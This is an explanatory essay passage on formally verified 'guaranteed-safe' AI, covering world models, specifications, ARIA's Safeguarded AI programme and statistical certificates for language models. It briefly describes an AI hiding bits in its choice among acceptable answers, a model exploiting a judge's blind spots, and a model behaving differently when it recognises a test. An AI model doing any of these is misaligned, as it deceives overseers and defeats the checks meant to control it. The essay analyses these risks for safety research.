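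Dalrymple and colleagues suggest two specifications for machines that make DNA, which differ in how hard they are to write and in what they guarantee. The first requires the machine to reject every sequence that could help to produce a pathogen, a toxic chemical or another harmful substance, and to accept sequences with beneficial uses. This needs a world model that relates molecular structure to disease. The second requires that the machine provably cannot make certain pathogens. It is much easier to write because people can name the pathogens in advance, but it offers no guarantee about pathogens that nobody has named.

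### Can the world model be accurate enough?

A year earlier, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) made the boldest claim for this approach, that people can precisely model physical, digital and social systems as formal systems. Critics reply that a mathematical proof is always about symbols, and that no engineered physical system has a proof of good behaviour of the kind proposed. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality.

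Biology is the critics' best example. In 2022, researchers simulated a very simple cell of about two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has roughly 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to cause harm. Hatfield-Dodds adds that biologists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

Defenders answer that a model can be sound without being precise. The water tank calculation gave only a range that must contain the volume. Similarly, they suggest that to show a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to check that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating a body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, just as the verifier rejected a safe pumping rate.

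This is a good answer to the demand for a complete simulation, but it changes the specification. A piece of DNA could be harmful without producing anything that enters cells like a virus, for example by coding for a toxin. Somebody would still have to show that the calculation never misses a protein that can enable entry into a cell. Most of biology does not yet have a safe range comparable to the one for water in a tank, which follows from arithmetic and a few measurements.

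Dalrymple and colleagues offer two more general replies. The first is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true and helps people find mistakes, but the assumptions can still be false. The second is that an AI system that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict their results, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This does not show that people could check such models, because the predictions might come from a huge network that nobody understands. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability where human behaviour is involved.

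AI researchers also use "world model" for a network that learns to predict what will happen next. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains why good prediction is not enough for a safety argument. Such a network may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety engineer needs to know how the risk changes if visibility gets worse while a car is driving, and when the assumptions behind the safety argument stop being true. Learned models usually leave those assumptions out.

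### Can the specification be complete?

Even in software, where a model can be exact, it is much easier to specify what a program does than to rule out every effect it has on others. Suppose an AI system sends a series of ordinary requests to somebody else's database, and together they trigger an unknown bug. Each request is permitted, so a condition on single requests would not prevent this. To exclude the accident, the specification would have to cover every system that the AI might reach, including those systems' undiscovered faults. Misinformation raises a similar problem, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears with the wrong date.

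Defenders reply that a specification can define a safe region and forbid the system to leave it, as the limits on the tank do, rather than list every harm. AI tools can search for surprising cases that a draft permits, and outsiders can read the draft and object. These are advantages where engineers know the safe region. But for a system with internet access, a region small enough to be provably safe might exclude most useful actions.

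A system could also obey the specification and hide a message in its choice among the acceptable answers. If 1,024 pumping schedules all meet the requirements, the choice of one can carry ten bits of information. The proposed defence is to require a proof that no other answer qualifies. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which reveals at most one bit. This could work for a tightly specified engineering problem, but is unlikely to work for a request to write a letter.

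There may be deeper limits as well. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. This alone is not a decisive objection, because verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, and the best tools still settle most of the problems in their annual contest.

### Does the approach cover only narrow uses?

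The two sides are closer on this point than they seem. Defenders accept that ordinary conversation is too open for a formal definition of safety, and they recommend the method for areas that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains, rather than for chatbots. As early as 2023, Dalrymple wrote in *Mathematics for Safe AI* that verifying fully general AI may be impossible. Dalrymple proposed using such AI to develop specifications for ambitious tasks, and then solutions that people can certify.

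Critics doubt that this avoids the problem. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes the use of AI to develop formally verified software, but does not expect such software to outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so the risks of unverified systems would remain in those tasks. In this view, restricting AI to the role of a tool is also unstable, because a few lines of code can turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is best and passing the answer to a robot.

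Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large to verify. This is true of verifying the weights, but the objection does not apply to the version of the proposal in which the verifier checks only the proposed action. The tank calculation would have been the same for a model of any size.

The defenders' strongest reply is that verified infrastructure is useful even if nobody can verify general AI. If a power grid's software has no exploitable flaws, an attacker's AI system will find none to exploit, however capable it is. That is a good reason to verify infrastructure, although doing so proves nothing about how an AI system behaves.

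### ARIA's programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is trying the idea in its *Safeguarded AI* programme, which has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's page on it. The programme began in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027, and its plan has changed a good deal since it started.

The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified gate. One strand of the programme was to train AI systems for this purpose. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA (2025) described the quick decision to abandon that strand and expand the work on tools, which received the £18 million set aside for the training. ARIA later cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical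 systems and made cybersecurity the main focus. Dalrymple, who had led the programme, became its technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, another of the 17 authors, took over.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for the change: AI had advanced faster than expected, and timely international agreement on a gate had become less likely. ARIA adds that events had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gate protects people much less if anybody can run a similar model without one.

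The new thesis still includes world models, specifications and proofs. A specification might set an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. This comparison makes sense for the water tank because leaving the pump off is also risky.

Ammann's list of acceptable proofs includes barrier functions, which can cover an unlimited period. A barrier function B gives every state a number, with

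B(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state and B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state.

If no possible step leads from a state with B ≤ 0 to one with B > 0, the system can never become unsafe. An AI system can search for such a function, and people need to trust only the program that checks it.

Even when proofs are easier to produce, people still have to examine the specification and the assumptions. Ammann wants tools that show them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. ARIA is also funding research on how the people affected could agree on acceptable risks, since mathematics cannot determine how much risk a town should accept. Another open question is how a proof's recipient can know that it applies to the machine in front of them. Critics had raised this too, because a changed chip or secret modification could make the proof irrelevant.

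ARIA's *Funded projects* page shows rolling funding open for work on cybersecurity. Some of the theory projects have closed and others continue. An earlier team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. Ammann's list of possible applications includes operating systems, medical devices and waste water, but not a general-purpose assistant.

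### Rules in ordinary language

Developers of general-purpose assistants write documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, that describe in ordinary language how their models should behave. Both cover what should take priority when instructions conflict. In Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking, such a document is a level 2 specification if an AI system interprets it.

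A verifier needs a condition it can compute for every input and output. "Do not help anybody to cause serious harm" is not such a condition, because it does not define "help", "serious" or "harm" in terms of tokens. A person can usually apply the rule to a particular conversation without such definitions.

Translating the document into logic would expose problems that readers normally solve by using their judgement. Take these two rules:

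- Keep the developer's instructions confidential.
- Answer the user's questions truthfully and completely.

Suppose a specification requires a model to answer users' questions and to keep the developer's instructions confidential. If a user asks what those instructions are, a sensible person following these rules would decline openly, without lying. But if a formal specification requires both rules, every possible output violates it, so no model can meet it. Its writers have to add an exception for this case, and then exceptions to that exception.

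If none of its rules applies to a situation, a formal specification permits every output there, including terrible ones. A human reader would look for the purpose of the rules and extend them to the situation. A text can therefore work quite well as guidance for people and still be useless as a formal specification, even if a program translates every sentence faithfully.

A second AI system could take the reader's place. Let J(x, y) be its score for how well the answer y to the request x follows the document. The specification would then be

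J(x, f(x)) ≥ t for every request x in some set,

where f is the model and t is a pass mark. This is at least a mathematical condition. But verifiers struggle with transformers of 70,000 parameters, and both f and J would have billions. Even a successful proof would show only that the model satisfies the judge, and training a model to score well on J rewards it for exploiting the judge's blind spots.

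Ammann's colleagues who work on guaranteed-safe AI see an advantage in formal specifications, since people can examine exactly what a formula requires. It is less clear how the words of an ordinary-language document affect the model's behaviour. But the document offers some guidance on the medicine question and on millions of other requests for which no formula exists.

### Certificates for language models

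People can still measure how often a model breaks a rule if they can recognise a violation. In a June keynote, *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, Singh (2026) described methods that certify properties such as the security of generated code and the risk of catastrophic answers in conversation. Singh, whose group at the University of Illinois works on formal guarantees for AI, argues that these methods support broader conclusions than benchmarks or red teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour.

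A statistical certificate can cover a large family of prompts instead of a fixed list. Suppose a request for a piece of code has ten places where the wording can vary, each with eight options. That makes 8¹⁰ prompts, or about 1.07 billion. A tester draws 1,000 of them at random, runs the model on each and uses a program to check the answers for certain security flaws. If the program finds flaws in 20 answers, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate over the whole family is below about 2.9%.

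Three choices determine what such a certificate means:

| Choice | In the example | What the certificate leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts | 1.07 billion wordings of one request | other requests and other wordings |
| The test for a violation | a program that looks for certain flaws | flaws that the program misses |
| The bound | below 2.9%, with 95% confidence | which prompts cause the failures |

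The certificate supports a conclusion about prompts that nobody tried, unlike a benchmark of 1,000 fixed questions. For conversations, the family would consist of whole sequences of messages, since a request that looks harmless alone may be dangerous given the five messages before it.

A failure rate averaged over random prompts gives weak assurance against an attacker, who does not choose prompts at random. If the true failure rate is 2%, about 21 million of the prompts in the family lead to flawed code, and the attacker needs only one. Dalrymple and colleagues add that, in any test, a model might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Random sampling does not solve this problem if every sample looks like a test.

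Singh also described ways to make a model obey a formal condition instead of measuring how often it does. One is to apply the condition while the model produces its answer. For example, if the answer must be a valid date, a program can block every token that would make a valid date impossible. The answer will then be a valid date, though it may be the wrong one.

Singh reports methods for building agents that provably satisfy formal constraints, including privacy constraints. A company might require that its agent send no outside messages after opening a customer's file. This rule depends on the order of two recorded actions, so an ordinary program can enforce it by blocking the message, whatever the language model outputs. The rule does not require a definition of harm, but it also blocks harmless replies to the customer, and it does not stop the agent from giving the customer bad advice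 before opening the file.
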